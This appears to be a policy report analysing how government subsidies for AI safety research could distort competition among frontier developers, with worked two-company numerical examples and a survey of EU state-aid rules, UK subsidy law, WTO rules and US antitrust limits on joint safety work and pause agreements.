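### Safety that officials can measure

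In the models, safety is a single number determined by the amount of safety work, but companies have stronger reasons to prevent some kinds of accident than others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that competition will lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, but argues that frontier developers neglect rare catastrophes. It cites reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous abilities.

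If that is right, a subsidy could improve one kind of safety while making another worse. Cheaper computing might lead a developer to make its chatbot more accurate but also to build a much more capable model that nobody knows how to control. A government that measured only accuracy would conclude that its subsidy had worked.

Relabelling would also undermine the safety shares in Gan's table. A developer could reclassify a fifth of its computing as safety work and report that its safety share had risen from 5 to 25 percent. It would still be doing the same work at the same speed, so the risk in Gan's higher-risk case would remain 75 percent. A certification-based subsidy avoids paying for labels, but nobody yet knows how to do the measurement it requires for catastrophic risks.

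### A government that knows who is careful

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* assumes that the government and all the developers know how productive each developer is and how seriously it takes disasters. It also assumes that the government can charge each developer a different price for computing. In reality, developers would present themselves in whatever way earned a subsidy, so if officials favoured careful developers, every applicant would claim to be careful.

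Small errors matter because the best choice can reverse between a somewhat careful developer and a much more careful one. An official would have to use policy documents and interviews to tell the two apart, and would also need to know θ and whether losing developers could still cause a disaster. If the official got any of these wrong, the subsidy might go to the developer whose success made the race more dangerous.

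Even the developers don't know each other well. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but doubted that anyone could enforce it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines two companies that would both like to stop, when each suspects that the other never will. If trust is low, they race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop at once or race to the end. Trust must be high before they become unlikely to race forever.

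In that model, better monitoring can both help and hinder restraint. If each company learns quickly that the other has stopped, a company that stops first loses less, because its rival soon follows. But a company that waits for its rival to stop first also loses less, so an agreement to stop together may collapse. An inspector who reports quickly could therefore make restraint harder before making it easier.

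Conditional funding might help companies judge each other's intentions. A developer that lets inspectors verify a pause gives its rivals better evidence than a conference speech would. The subsidy has to be modest for this to work. A reckless developer would also accept strict conditions for a large enough sum, so the larger the subsidy, the less accepting it reveals about a company.

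## How can a safety subsidy distort competition, and when can it correct a distortion?

A selective subsidy moves sales and profits between companies even if it has no effect on the risk of a disaster. It can change prices, determine which companies survive and keep new ones out. It distorts competition when the recipient wins customers because of the public money rather than a better or cheaper product. But competition without subsidies can have a similar fault, because a company that pays for precautions may lose customers to a rival that skips them.

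### Two companies and a subsidy of 6

Suppose companies A and B sell the same AI service. The price is 100 minus the total quantity they sell, and each unit costs 40 to supply. These figures, like the others in this example, are invented. Each company chooses how much to sell, knowing that every extra unit lowers the price of all the others. If each makes its best choice given what the other sells, then

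sales = (100 − 2 × own unit cost + rival's unit cost) / 3,

and a company's profit is the square of its sales.

| | A sells | B sells | Price | A's profit | B's profit | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy or safety cost | 20 | 20 | 60 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| A gets a subsidy of 6 per unit | 24 | 18 | 58 | 576 | 324 | 144 |
| A alone bears a safety cost of 6 per unit | 16 | 22 | 62 | 256 | 484 | 0 |
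| A bears the safety cost and gets the subsidy | 20 | 20 | 60 | 400 | 400 | 120 |
| Both bear the safety cost, without a subsidy | 18 | 18 | 64 | 324 | 324 | 0 |

In the second row, B loses 76 of profit although it is as efficient as A. A gains 176, which is more than taxpayers pay, because it also takes sales from B. Customers gain 82 from the lower price. The total gains exceed the total losses by 38, because two companies facing little competition sell less than would be best for everyone. A subsidy can therefore be unfair to B and still leave the country slightly better off. The benefit disappears if raising each dollar of tax does more than 26 cents of damage elsewhere in the economy.

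In the third row, the distortion comes from the market. B sells more than A only because B takes no precautions. The same subsidy of 6 now restores equal sales.

The subsidy has to match the safety cost to correct the distortion. If A persuades officials that its precautions cost 12 per unit when they really cost 6, and they pay 12, it sells 24 and earns 576, just as if it had no safety cost and a subsidy of 6. If customers would pay 6 more for the safer service, A could recover its safety costs from them and would sell 20 without help, so any subsidy would give it an unfair advantage.

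A safety requirement for both companies would also put them on equal terms. It would need no public money and would make B careful as well, but customers would pay 64 instead of 60.

### Why a fixed grant takes longer to affect the market

Suppose the government instead gives A a single payment of 144, however much it sells. Another unit still costs A 40 to supply and still lowers the price, so A has no reason to sell more. Both companies go on selling 20 units at a price of 60, so A earns 544 and B earns 400. Most research grants work like this, so their effects on competition may not appear in prices for years.

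One such effect is on which company survives. If each company also has fixed costs of 450 a year, both lose 50, and eventually one has to close. A grant of 100 a year turns A's loss into a profit, so B closes first. A then has the market to itself and sells 30 at a price of 70. The price would have risen to 70 whichever company closed, but B closed rather than A because of the grant.

A grant can also bring in a new company. With three companies, each would sell 15 at a price of 55 and earn 225 before fixed costs. If those costs were 250, a third company would stay out unless it got a grant of more than 25. Customers would benefit from its arrival, but the two existing companies would each start losing 25 a year. If one of them left, the price would go back to 60, and the government would have paid to replace one company with another.

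A subsidy can also distort competition through hiring, because few people can do safety research on large models and training more takes years. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao et al., 2024) reports that research scientists at companies such as Meta earned about $335,000 a year. At that salary, a $10 million grant would pay about 30 scientists for a year. If the recipient recruited them from smaller developers, those developers would have to raise salaries or do less research.

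### How safety money reaches the rest of a business

If a developer planned to spend $50 million on safety and the government pays $20 million of it, the developer has $20 million more for other purposes. How much this hurts rivals depends on how easily the developer could already raise money. A rich company has probably funded every project it expects to be profitable, so it may borrow less or pay its shareholders more. A company short of cash is more likely to spend the money on cutting prices or improving its product, which could be good for competition if that company is challenging a dominant one.

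Safety research may also improve the product directly. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, suggest that companies trying to build better coding assistants may make AI more controllable as a by-product. It is just as plausible that publicly funded research on control could produce a better coding assistant. If the research made each unit of A's service worth 6 more to customers, A would sell 24 and B would sell 18, the same as with a subsidy of 6 per unit. A fixed grant could therefore shift sales in its second year even if it had no effect on them in its first.

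Eligibility rules can favour large companies even if they set no size requirement. Suppose a safety tax credit refunds 25 percent of spending on qualifying research, but applying and passing the audit costs $500,000. A company that spends less than $2 million on such research would lose money by applying. A start-up with no profits owes no profits tax, so it would also gain nothing from the credit for now unless the government paid the credit in cash.

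The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, makes a similar argument about regulation. It points out that more than a thousand small American banks have closed since the Dodd-Frank Act tightened financial rules in 2010, while the largest banks have grown. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s. The firm also has a financial interest in the argument, since it invests in start-ups that would have to follow any new AI rules. But compliance has fixed costs, and these are lower per customer for a company with more customers.

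Companies in a publicly funded programme may also learn what future standards will require. A developer that helps officials design a test can start adapting its models months before its rivals see the test. The test may even suit that developer's methods better than its rivals' methods.

Nuclear power shows how long such an advantage can last. Bryan and Teodoridis recount that engineers were studying dozens of types of reactor in the 1950s. The American government subsidised research and liability insurance, but by 1962 its Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and safety rules came to favour the same designs. Light water reactors took over the world market, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising type for either safety or efficiency. An AI programme that supported only established safety methods could give the companies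 that use them a similarly lasting advantage.

### Who shapes the programme?

Regulatory capture occurs when officials come to serve the companies they are supposed to oversee. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar accusation in 2023, arguing that some supporters of AI regulation were acting in bad faith and exploiting genuine concerns to win favourable conditions for themselves (Fortune, 2023). The worry returned in September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics, including Andreessen's business partner Ben Horowitz, warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

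In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can start a race to the bottom. But he points out that Amodei's company is winning the AI race, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Subsidies raise the same concern because only a few companies know how frontier models work, so officials designing a safety programme will probably ask those companies what it should pay for.

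The two-company example suggests why a company's motives are hard to judge. If A already bears the safety cost, its profit rises from 256 to 324 when a rule makes B bear it too. A would therefore support the rule whether it was sincere or cynical. If the rule cost B 12 per unit, because B had to change more of its systems, A would earn 400 and B only 196. Officials would learn more from comparing what the rule would cost each company than from asking who supports it.

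China's shipbuilding policy is an example of officials choosing badly. To reduce overcapacity, the government published a "white list" of favoured shipyards. Economists who studied the list report on VoxEU that it favoured state-owned companies and left out the most efficient shipyards. This does not prove that the shipyards influenced the list, but it shows that a government can direct support towards companies close to it.

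### Companies that expect a rescue

A government can favour a company without paying it anything if lenders expect the government to rescue it. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said a federal "backstop" could lower the cost of financing and let companies borrow more against their own capital. She soon said the word had muddied her point, according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*.

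Her boss, Sam Altman, wrote the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions (Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025)). David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, also ruled out a federal bailout, according to Tom's Hardware. But Common Dreams quoted Altman as saying earlier that the government would probably end up as "the insurer of last resort" because AI would be so important to the economy.

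Suppose a developer borrows $20 billion. If lenders would normally charge 9 percent but accept 7 percent because they expect the government to rescue it, the developer saves $400 million a year in interest. The government has spent nothing and may have denied that it would help. A smaller rival that nobody expects the government to save still pays 9 percent.

A safety programme could encourage this belief by making one developer the government's main partner, and government ownership could encourage it further. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (July 2026) reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the American government 5 percent of the company, which would be worth about $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion or so valuation OpenAI later sought. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not discussed such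 a stake with the White House. If only one of two rivals gave the government a stake, officials would have a financial reason to favour it.

Matthew Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, urges politicians to prepare now to resist demands for a rescue if the AI boom collapses. The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) asks Democrats to reject public rescue money under any circumstances.

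Lenders may doubt such a promise, because a government facing a financial crisis could break it. Safety grants can at least avoid adding to the problem by requiring recipients to hand their data and methods to a public institute if they close. The government could then preserve the research without rescuing the company.

### When countries outbid each other

Governments may also subsidise their own companies to help them win sales abroad. Suppose A and B are in different countries and sell only to customers in a third. Each government decides whether to pay its company 6 per unit. The table shows each country's gain, which is its company's profit minus the subsidy.

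| | Country A's gain | Country B's gain | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither subsidises | 400 | 400 | 60 |
| Only A subsidises | 432 | 324 | 58 |
| Both subsidise | 352 | 352 | 56 |

Country A gains 32 by subsidising alone. Country B can then reduce its loss by subsidising too, but each country ends up 48 worse off than if neither had subsidised. Customers in the third country get cheaper AI at the expense of taxpayers in A and B.

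Governments have long supported their chipmakers in this way. A new chip factory costs about $20 billion, and governments hope early support will give their companies a lasting lead (Bown and Wang, 2024). After the American CHIPS Act of 2022, similar subsidies elsewhere raised fears of an international race (NBER, *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry*). *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) found that China's support for its chipmakers was large but not exceptional for the size of its market.

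Their research also suggests why a race to subsidise safety might be less wasteful. Chip factories work with customers and suppliers in other countries, and some of what they learn spreads through those relationships. Goldberg and colleagues point out that subsidies can benefit the world when their effects cross borders like this. Published safety research would spread even more easily, so if two governments competed to fund it, each would benefit from the other's spending. But companies can also keep knowledge from foreign rivals, and a "safety" subsidy that mainly lowered a national champion's costs would recreate the situation in the table above.

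### What subsidies did to competition in other industries

*Industrial Policy and Competition* (Aghion, Cai and colleagues, 2015) gives the most encouraging evidence that subsidies and competition can be compatible. The study covered medium-sized and large Chinese manufacturers from 1998 to 2007 and tested whether companies became more productive when the government spread its support more evenly within their industry. To avoid confusing cause and effect, the measure of evenness for each company excluded that company's own subsidy.

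Productivity was up to about 4 percentage points higher when subsidies were spread as widely as possible than when one company received them all. For tax breaks, the difference was 9 to 10 points. The effect of spreading subsidies was about three times as large when the measure gave more weight to young companies, but no larger when it gave more weight to large ones.

Aghion and colleagues explain this with a model of two companies that can enter the same line of business or avoid each other. If the government makes one line attractive to both, they have to compete there, and each tries to get ahead by becoming more efficient. A tax break for only one of them would not lead both to enter the same line. The explanation fails if the two collude, which is a greater risk when an industry has few companies.

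The study's measure of spread equals 1 − 1/*n* when *n* companies get equal amounts. Going from one recipient to two therefore achieves half of the possible increase, and going to six achieves 83 percent. If the result applied to AI, a government could get most of the benefit by supporting six developers equally. But the study measured productivity, not safety, and its industries had far more companies than frontier AI does.

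Other studies of Asian industrial policy are less favourable. *Chinese government's corporate subsidies have had little effect on firms' productivity* (2023) describes research showing that more recent Chinese subsidies did little to raise recipients' productivity. A study by Minho Kim, Munseob Lee and Yongseok Shin, summarised on VoxDev, found that South Korea's promotion of heavy industry in the 1970s would have worked better if it had not made the industry more concentrated.

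China's support for shipbuilding shows the risk of subsidising new companies indiscriminately. *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) compares different kinds of support using company data from 1998 to 2014. The policy greatly increased China's share of the world market, but it earned low returns and left the industry with many small shipyards and idle capacity. Subsidies for entering the industry were wasteful because they attracted small, inefficient companies, according to the Cato Institute's brief on the study, also titled *Industrial Policy Implementation*. Subsidies for production and investment went more to large, efficient shipyards.

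This seems to contradict the finding that helping young companies works well, but the difference may lie in the industries. A shipyard's cost per ship falls as it grows, so dividing the same orders among more shipyards is expensive. Training frontier models also has economies of scale, so a subsidy that created three more frontier developers might leave all three too small to compete. Companies that audit models or build safety tools need much less capital, so support for new ones is more likely to increase competition.

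### Who keeps the subsidy?

A subsidy for companies that use AI may end up with the developer that supplies them. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a theoretical market with a leading developer, a business that builds a product on its AI model, and a rival developer that arrives later. The leading developer may charge a low fee at first so that the business gains experience with its AI model and finds it hard to switch.

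A subsidy can make this strategy less attractive than charging a high fee straight away. In some cases the developer then raises its fee by more than the subsidy and shares less of the information that helps the business adapt its model. For example, if the fee rose from $10 to $13 after the government offered a $2 subsidy, the business would pay $11, a dollar more than before. In other cases a small subsidy benefits both developers, as well as the business and its customers. The outcome depends on how much the business learns from using the model.

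This matters for Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's plan to give tax breaks to customers who buy secure AI products. If only one developer's products qualified, that developer could raise its prices and keep much of the money. If several did, competition between them would limit the price increase.

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) models two businesses that pay a developer to adapt its model to their own data and then compete for customers. Subsidising the computing helps consumers in this analysis only if computing and data preparation are fairly cheap. When computing and data preparation are expensive, policies that strengthen price competition work better. Encouraging the businesses to compete on quality, for instance by stopping misleading claims about AI products, always helps consumers in the analysis. It also raises the developer's profit and lowers the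 two businesses' profits.

Chinese cities already offer such computing subsidies, and Beijing has promised 100 million yuan (about $14 million) a year. Qian and colleagues suggest that these subsidies may become more useful as computing gets cheaper, so a programme that fails today might work later.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that competition between businesses that use a model generally increases spending on safety, so a subsidy that drove some of these businesses out of the market could also reduce the demand for safety.

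### Why defenders accept some distortion

Defenders of safety subsidies can argue that careful companies are already at a disadvantage. The size of that disadvantage depends partly on how many rivals they have. Bryan and Teodoridis cite work by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole on companies that care about morality as well as profit. Tougher competition makes it harder for such a company to win customers, but it also reduces the profit the company gives up by behaving well.

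Both effects appear in the two-company example. If only A bears the safety cost, its profit falls by 144, or 36 percent. With three companies, its profit falls by only 115, but that is 51 percent of what it would otherwise earn. If A had fixed costs of 150, it would survive in the two-company market but have to close in the three-company market. A subsidy would then keep a careful company in the market, which would also benefit customers.

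Critics' strongest reply is that the largest companies already get so much help that they have no disadvantage to correct. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who sees the American government as close to underwriting the AI market, says government subsidies make the largest AI companies unlikely to take a financial hit. In the example, if other public support already lowers A's costs by 6 per unit, it offsets A's safety cost and both companies sell 20. A further safety subsidy of 6 would raise A's sales to 24 and lower the other company's to 18. Officials would therefore have to count all of a company's public support before deciding that it deserved more.

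Defenders can answer that this is an argument about who should get the money, and that some could go to universities. According to Klyman and colleagues, the global AI industry invested more than $340 billion in 2021, while American government agencies gave $1.5 billion to academic AI research. They argue that universities with enough resources could judge AI policy more neutrally than companies can. They work at or with Stanford, which would benefit from such funding, but their figures suggest that public money has so far done little to balance the industry's influence.

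### Ways to keep the money neutral

Publishing the results is the most effective way to prevent a research grant from favouring its recipient. Suppose a publicly funded method lowers the cost of supplying the service by 6 per unit. If A keeps the method secret, A sells 24 and B sells 18. If A publishes it, both sell 22 and the price falls to 56. Each then earns 484. For A, this is less than the 576 it would earn by keeping the method secret, but more than the 400 it earned before. A might therefore accept a requirement to publish if it could not afford the research alone.

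Everyone should also see new tests at the same time, so that companies in the programme get no head start. But publishing some findings would help criminals, and large companies would still have more staff to put a new method to use. Xu and colleagues also find that forcing a developer to share everything that helps customers adapt its model can lead it to raise its fee, because customers can then switch to a rival more easily. This finding concerns the model and the tools for adapting it, so it is a reason to limit the condition to safety results.

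Equal eligibility means offering every company the same terms, not the same amount. If company A takes precautions and company B does not, a payment for verified safety costs should go only to A, as long as B could get it by doing the same work. To include small companies, the government could pay part of their audit costs and give cash instead of a tax credit to those that owe no tax. Equal terms would still favour a company that was already large, because it would have more safety work to claim for.

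A cap limits that advantage. If a 25 percent credit stopped at $5 million per company, a developer would reach the limit with $20 million of research. One that spent $400 million would get $5 million instead of $100 million. Above the limit, the credit would give a company no incentive to do more research. But large, research-intensive companies hardly respond to general tax credits, so a cap might save taxpayers a great deal and lose little research. It would be a poor choice, though, for safety work that only a frontier developer can do.

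Competitive awards suit that kind of work better. The government describes the result it wants, such as a better test for deception, and companies and universities submit proposals. Rivals' bids make it harder to exaggerate costs. The government should judge results rather than insist on a method, or it may repeat the mistake it made with reactors. It could also choose several winners, which would fund more than one approach and spread the money in the way that worked well in China. With only a few bidders, however, companies might agree to keep their bids high, and an experienced applicant might win by writing the best proposal.

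Direct support for universities and small developers reduces the largest companies' lead faster than any of these rules. In the same week of 2024, Princeton announced that it would buy 300 of Nvidia's best chips and Meta announced that it would buy 350,000. Shared public computing would let smaller groups check the large developers' claims and develop their own safety tools. Some of this support will probably reach the large companies anyway. By 2020, nearly 70 percent of new PhDs in AI were taking jobs in industry, so safety researchers trained on a university grant may go on to work for a frontier developer.

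## What do subsidy and competition laws allow?

Suppose a government offers a frontier developer a grant covering half of its safety research, provided the developer lets outsiders test each new model before release. The developer plans to spend 100 million a year (in euros, pounds or dollars) on this research, so the grant is 50 million. No court or regulator is publicly known to have ruled on a scheme like this. The relevant legal rules are mostly well established, but applying them here is partly a matter of judgement.

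Subsidy law limits what the government may pay, and competition law (antitrust law in the US) limits what developers may agree among themselves. Competition law matters here because some safety measures only work if rivals adopt them together.

### The European Union's limits on research aid

*State aid* is the EU's term for selective public support that may distort competition and trade. The EU treaty prohibits it in principle but allows exceptions, as a draft of the European Commission's *Framework for State aid for research and development and innovation* (2021) explains. Under Article 107, a measure is state aid if it meets four tests:

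- The money comes from the state.
- It gives a business an advantage that the market would not.
- It favours certain businesses or products.
- It may distort competition and affect trade between member countries.

The grant would almost certainly meet all four conditions for state aid. The developer could argue that the money is not aid because it is a market-price fee for admitting the testers, but it would be odd to set such a fee at half of a research budget. The grant's safety purpose would not help either, because EU courts classify a measure by its effects rather than its aims.

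The third test, selectivity, matters most for tax relief. A research credit open to every company in a country is not normally state aid, but one for AI developers alone probably would be. Officials can also make a general tax selective by treating one company differently. In 2024 the EU's highest court upheld a decision that Ireland had done this for Apple, which had to pay back about €13 billion.

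A government must normally notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and wait for its approval before paying aid. If it doesn't, the recipient may have to return the money with interest. The General Block Exemption Regulation removes this step for whole categories of aid by approving them in advance. According to the Commission's *Review of the General Block Exemption Regulation*, 69 percent of active aid measures relied on it in 2024.

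The exemption limits the share of a research project's cost that a government may pay. The Research Council of Norway, which awards grants under the same rules, lists the current limits. The basic shares in the second column have not changed since *Commission Regulation (EU) No 651/2014*.

| Type of research | Large company | Large company that publishes widely | Small company that publishes widely |
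|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental: new knowledge with no commercial use in view | 100 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Industrial: new knowledge for better products | 50 percent | 65 percent | 80 percent |
| Experimental development: existing knowledge turned into products | 25 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |

Publication adds 15 percentage points, being a small company adds 20, and being a medium-sized company adds 10, up to a maximum of 80 percent. A company can earn the 15 points without publishing if it licenses its patented results to everyone at a market price, an arrangement similar to the shared patent that Arbel suggests for AI safety methods.

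These limits suit safety research fairly well because they let governments pay most for the work with the least commercial value, which companies are least likely to fund themselves. A study of why models deceive people might count as fundamental research, while making the next chatbot more reliable would probably count as experimental development.

Suppose €10 million of the developer's research is fundamental, €30 million is industrial and €60 million is experimental development. The government could pay at most €10 million, €15 million and €15 million of these, or €40 million in total, so a €50 million grant covering half the research would be too large. If the developer published its results widely, the maximum would rise to €53.5 million and the grant would be allowed. Routine tests before a release might not count as research, so the government might have to pay for them separately.

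The grant would also be too big for the exemption, which covers up to €25 million per company and project when the work is mainly experimental development. The limit is €35 million for mainly industrial research and €55 million for mainly fundamental research. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1315* (2023) doubles these limits for some joint projects by companies in several countries. Without the exemption, the government would have to ask for individual approval and show that the aid changes what the developer does and is no larger than necessary.

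The Commission can approve aid that comes with conditions. In 2024 it approved €5 billion of German aid for a chip factory part-owned by TSMC. The factory's owners had promised to prioritize certain orders during a shortage and to support small companies and universities. A promise to allow outside testing would be different in kind, but it would also strengthen the case that the public gets something in return.

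The exemption could exclude some AI developers altogether, because it does not cover an "undertaking in difficulty", which includes a company that has lost more than half of the capital its shareholders put in. A developer that had raised €10 billion from shareholders and lost €6 billion would be ineligible, even if investors were eager to give it more. The Research Council of Norway also applies the test to the whole corporate group, so such a developer could not qualify through a healthy European subsidiary.

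The current exemption expires on 31 December 2026, and the European Commission planned to have a replacement in force the next day. The replacement was still a draft on 28 October, when The Guild, an association of research universities, commented on it in *Universities call for smarter State aid rules to strengthen Europe's innovation capacity* (2026).

Lexxion's *The Draft New GBER* describes the main changes. Governments could treat industrial research and experimental development as a single category, called applied research, and pay a higher share of the cost when the sum is small. Some start-ups could get research aid despite heavy losses. The draft keeps an existing rule that a one-off grant to a large company must lead it to expand its project, speed it up or spend more on it. But governments would no longer have to evaluate schemes with budgets above €150 million a year, which would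 make it harder to tell whether a large safety programme had led to any additional research.

Public research is much easier to fund, because a university's independent research is not normally an economic activity and paying for it is therefore not state aid. Public computing can also fall outside the state aid rules if businesses use no more than 20 percent of its capacity each year, according to the Research Council of Norway. A government could therefore let safety researchers use a public computer for free and still rent some time on it to companies.

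### Britain's seven principles

After Brexit, Britain passed its own subsidy law, the Subsidy Control Act 2022. It covers public support that gives particular businesses an advantage and could affect competition, investment or trade. The body awarding a subsidy judges for itself whether the subsidy meets seven principles. The first column of the table paraphrases the law, and the second gives a judgement about the scheme.

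| A subsidy should | How the grant might fare |
|---|---|
| Correct a market failure or an unfairness | Well, if the developer publishes findings that others can use |
| Be proportionate and no larger than necessary | Doubtful, because half may be more than the developer needs |
| Change what the recipient does | Well for the testing, less clearly for the research |
| Not normally pay for what the recipient would have funded anyway | Badly, if the research was already planned |
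| Be a suitable tool, with no less distorting alternative | Officials must explain why they don't simply require the tests by law |
| Do as little harm as possible to competition and investment | Better if rivals can apply on the same terms |
| Do more good than harm | Depends on what the tests find |

Suppose the developer would spend £60 million on safety without the grant and £100 million with it. The £50 million grant would then exceed the £40 million of research it adds, and the developer's own spending would fall by £10 million. Paying for half of the increase would cost only £20 million and fit the fourth principle much better. Officials could defend the other £30 million only as payment for the outside testing, and they would need evidence that the developer would not accept less.

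Officials must first refer a subsidy of this size to the Subsidy Advice Unit, part of the Competition and Markets Authority. The unit comments on their reasoning but can't block the payment. A rival can then ask the Competition Appeal Tribunal to review the decision, usually within a month of its publication. The tribunal checks whether officials acted lawfully and rationally, not whether it would have made the same choice, and it can order the recipient to repay the money. British officials therefore have more freedom than EU governments, but a developer that accepts the money is less certain of keeping it.

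### Trade rules written for goods

The World Trade Organization's subsidies agreement covers government financial contributions that benefit the recipient and are *specific*, meaning limited to certain companies or industries. A subsidy is generally not specific if any company that meets neutral criteria gets it automatically, but it can be specific in practice if a few companies receive most of the money. The invented grant is clearly specific, and a safety tax credit might be too if six developers collected nearly all of it.

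Most specific subsidies are legal unless another country shows that they harm it, for instance by taking sales from its companies. Subsidies conditional on exporting, or on using domestic rather than imported goods, are banned outright. A government that paid for safety research only if the developer used domestically made chips would probably break this ban.

Until the end of 1999, WTO rules let governments pay up to 75 percent of the cost of industrial research, or half the cost of turning it into an early prototype, without facing a challenge. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that research support from the American space agency NASA had helped Boeing develop its 787 aircraft and had seriously harmed the interests of the EU, where Boeing's rival Airbus is based. Governments therefore can't defend a payment by calling it research support if it gives one company a commercial lead.

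The WTO's subsidies agreement may not apply to AI, because it covers only goods. A model that customers use over the internet is probably a service, and WTO members have agreed only to negotiate about subsidies for services. A grant to an AI developer would be easier to challenge if it helped the developer sell robots, which are goods.

Enforcement of WTO rules is weak. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, so a country that loses a case can often block the ruling by appealing. The EU, Britain and some other members have agreed on a substitute appeals process, but the United States has not joined.

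### America's limits on spending power

No general American law prohibits federal subsidies on the grounds that they distort competition. Congress can pass a law to help a single company, as it did in 1979 when it authorised $1.5 billion of loan guarantees for the carmaker Chrysler. Antitrust law doesn't apply to the federal government itself.

Under the Constitution, an agency can spend only what Congress has provided, for the purposes Congress allows. Natcast, a chip research centre, lost its funding because the Justice Department decided that the law did not permit its creation. An agency that wanted to give the $50 million grant would therefore need a law that covers the research and, ideally, the testing condition.

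The agency must also follow its own rules and give sensible reasons, or a court may overturn the award under the Administrative Procedure Act. A competitor that lost out can often sue on these grounds, but an ordinary taxpayer usually can't. If the government mainly wanted the test results for its own use, the law might treat the deal as a purchase rather than a grant, and federal purchases normally require open competition.

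The Constitution also limits the conditions the government can attach to funding. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require groups receiving money to fight HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government may set conditions on the work it funds, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside that work. A testing condition mostly regulates conduct, so courts would probably uphold it. They would be much more likely to strike down a condition requiring a developer to endorse the government's view of AI risk.

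### When rivals work together on safety

A grant to one developer does not require it to deal with its competitors. But developers may also want to test each other's models, share accident reports or agree on common standards. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, even when the companies mean well.

Courts treat agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output as illegal *per se*, which means they don't consider whether an agreement did any good. They judge most other agreements by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

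Most joint safety work would probably be legal. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) concludes that testing each other's models, sharing accident reports and jointly building models for safety tests are unlikely to raise serious concerns. Developers already do some of this. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models, and the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share certain information.

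Developers still argue that legal uncertainty discourages them from coordinating on safety. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety coordination the law permits. Federal agencies, state governments and private companies can all bring antitrust cases, and a private company that wins normally collects three times its losses. Felstead argues that defending even a case it expects to win may cost a developer more than the joint work is worth.

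In 2019, four carmakers agreed with California to meet stricter pollution standards than the federal government wanted, and the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation. It closed the case about five months later without taking action, but an AI developer's lawyers could reasonably cite it as a warning.

Companies may also use this fear as an excuse for not helping a rival. A company can use a business review to ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Felstead found no legal obstacle to such a request, but also no sign that a frontier developer had made one. One possible reason is that the department may decline to give an opinion, which would leave the company more worried than before.

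### Agreeing to slow down

Agreements to delay or pause development are much harder to defend, because a court may see them as restrictions on output. Alaga and Schuett first proposed in 2023 that developers stop work when a model shows dangerous abilities, and Felstead assesses four versions of this plan.

| How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
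| Developers sign a contract to pause if any of their models fails a test | Considerable, since a court might treat it as illegal per se |
| Each signs separately with the same auditor, and one developer's failure makes the others pause too | Some, but an independent auditor and objective tests would help the defence |
| A law requires the pause | None for companies that obey it |

OpenAI's charter could raise the problem. It promises that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start helping, a careful project that is close to building artificial general intelligence. Stopping alone would be legal, but Felstead points out that helping would probably require an agreement with the competitor.

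A pause agreed between developers might be unlawful even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled on an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding and argued that cheap engineering endangers the public. The court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Developers could still argue that a pause gives customers a better product. They would find it much harder to defend it on the ground that it might save the lives of people who are not customers, although the harm to those people is the main economic reason for intervening.

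This matters because a common limit on speed reduces danger most in Gan's model, far more than extra safety work does. In the same model, developers would also slow down if they all published their capability findings at once. None could get ahead, so all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. A developer may publish on its own without breaking antitrust law. An agreement among rivals to publish would need more care, because they would be sharing information they normally compete over, and the agreement would also help criminals and foreign competitors.

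Developers may, however, jointly ask the government for a limit they could not legally agree on among themselves. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims since 1961, even when the companies hope to gain from the law they request.

### A research law from the 1980s

Congress dealt with a similar fear in other industries in 1984, when it passed a law to encourage joint research. It broadened the law in 1993 and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Under the act, courts must judge a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason, even if they might otherwise have treated it as illegal per se.

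Companies that notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, usually within 90 days of signing, get further protection. If a rival proves that it lost $100 million because of the venture, the companies owe that amount plus interest and legal costs, instead of three times the loss. If the companies win, they may be able to recover their legal fees.

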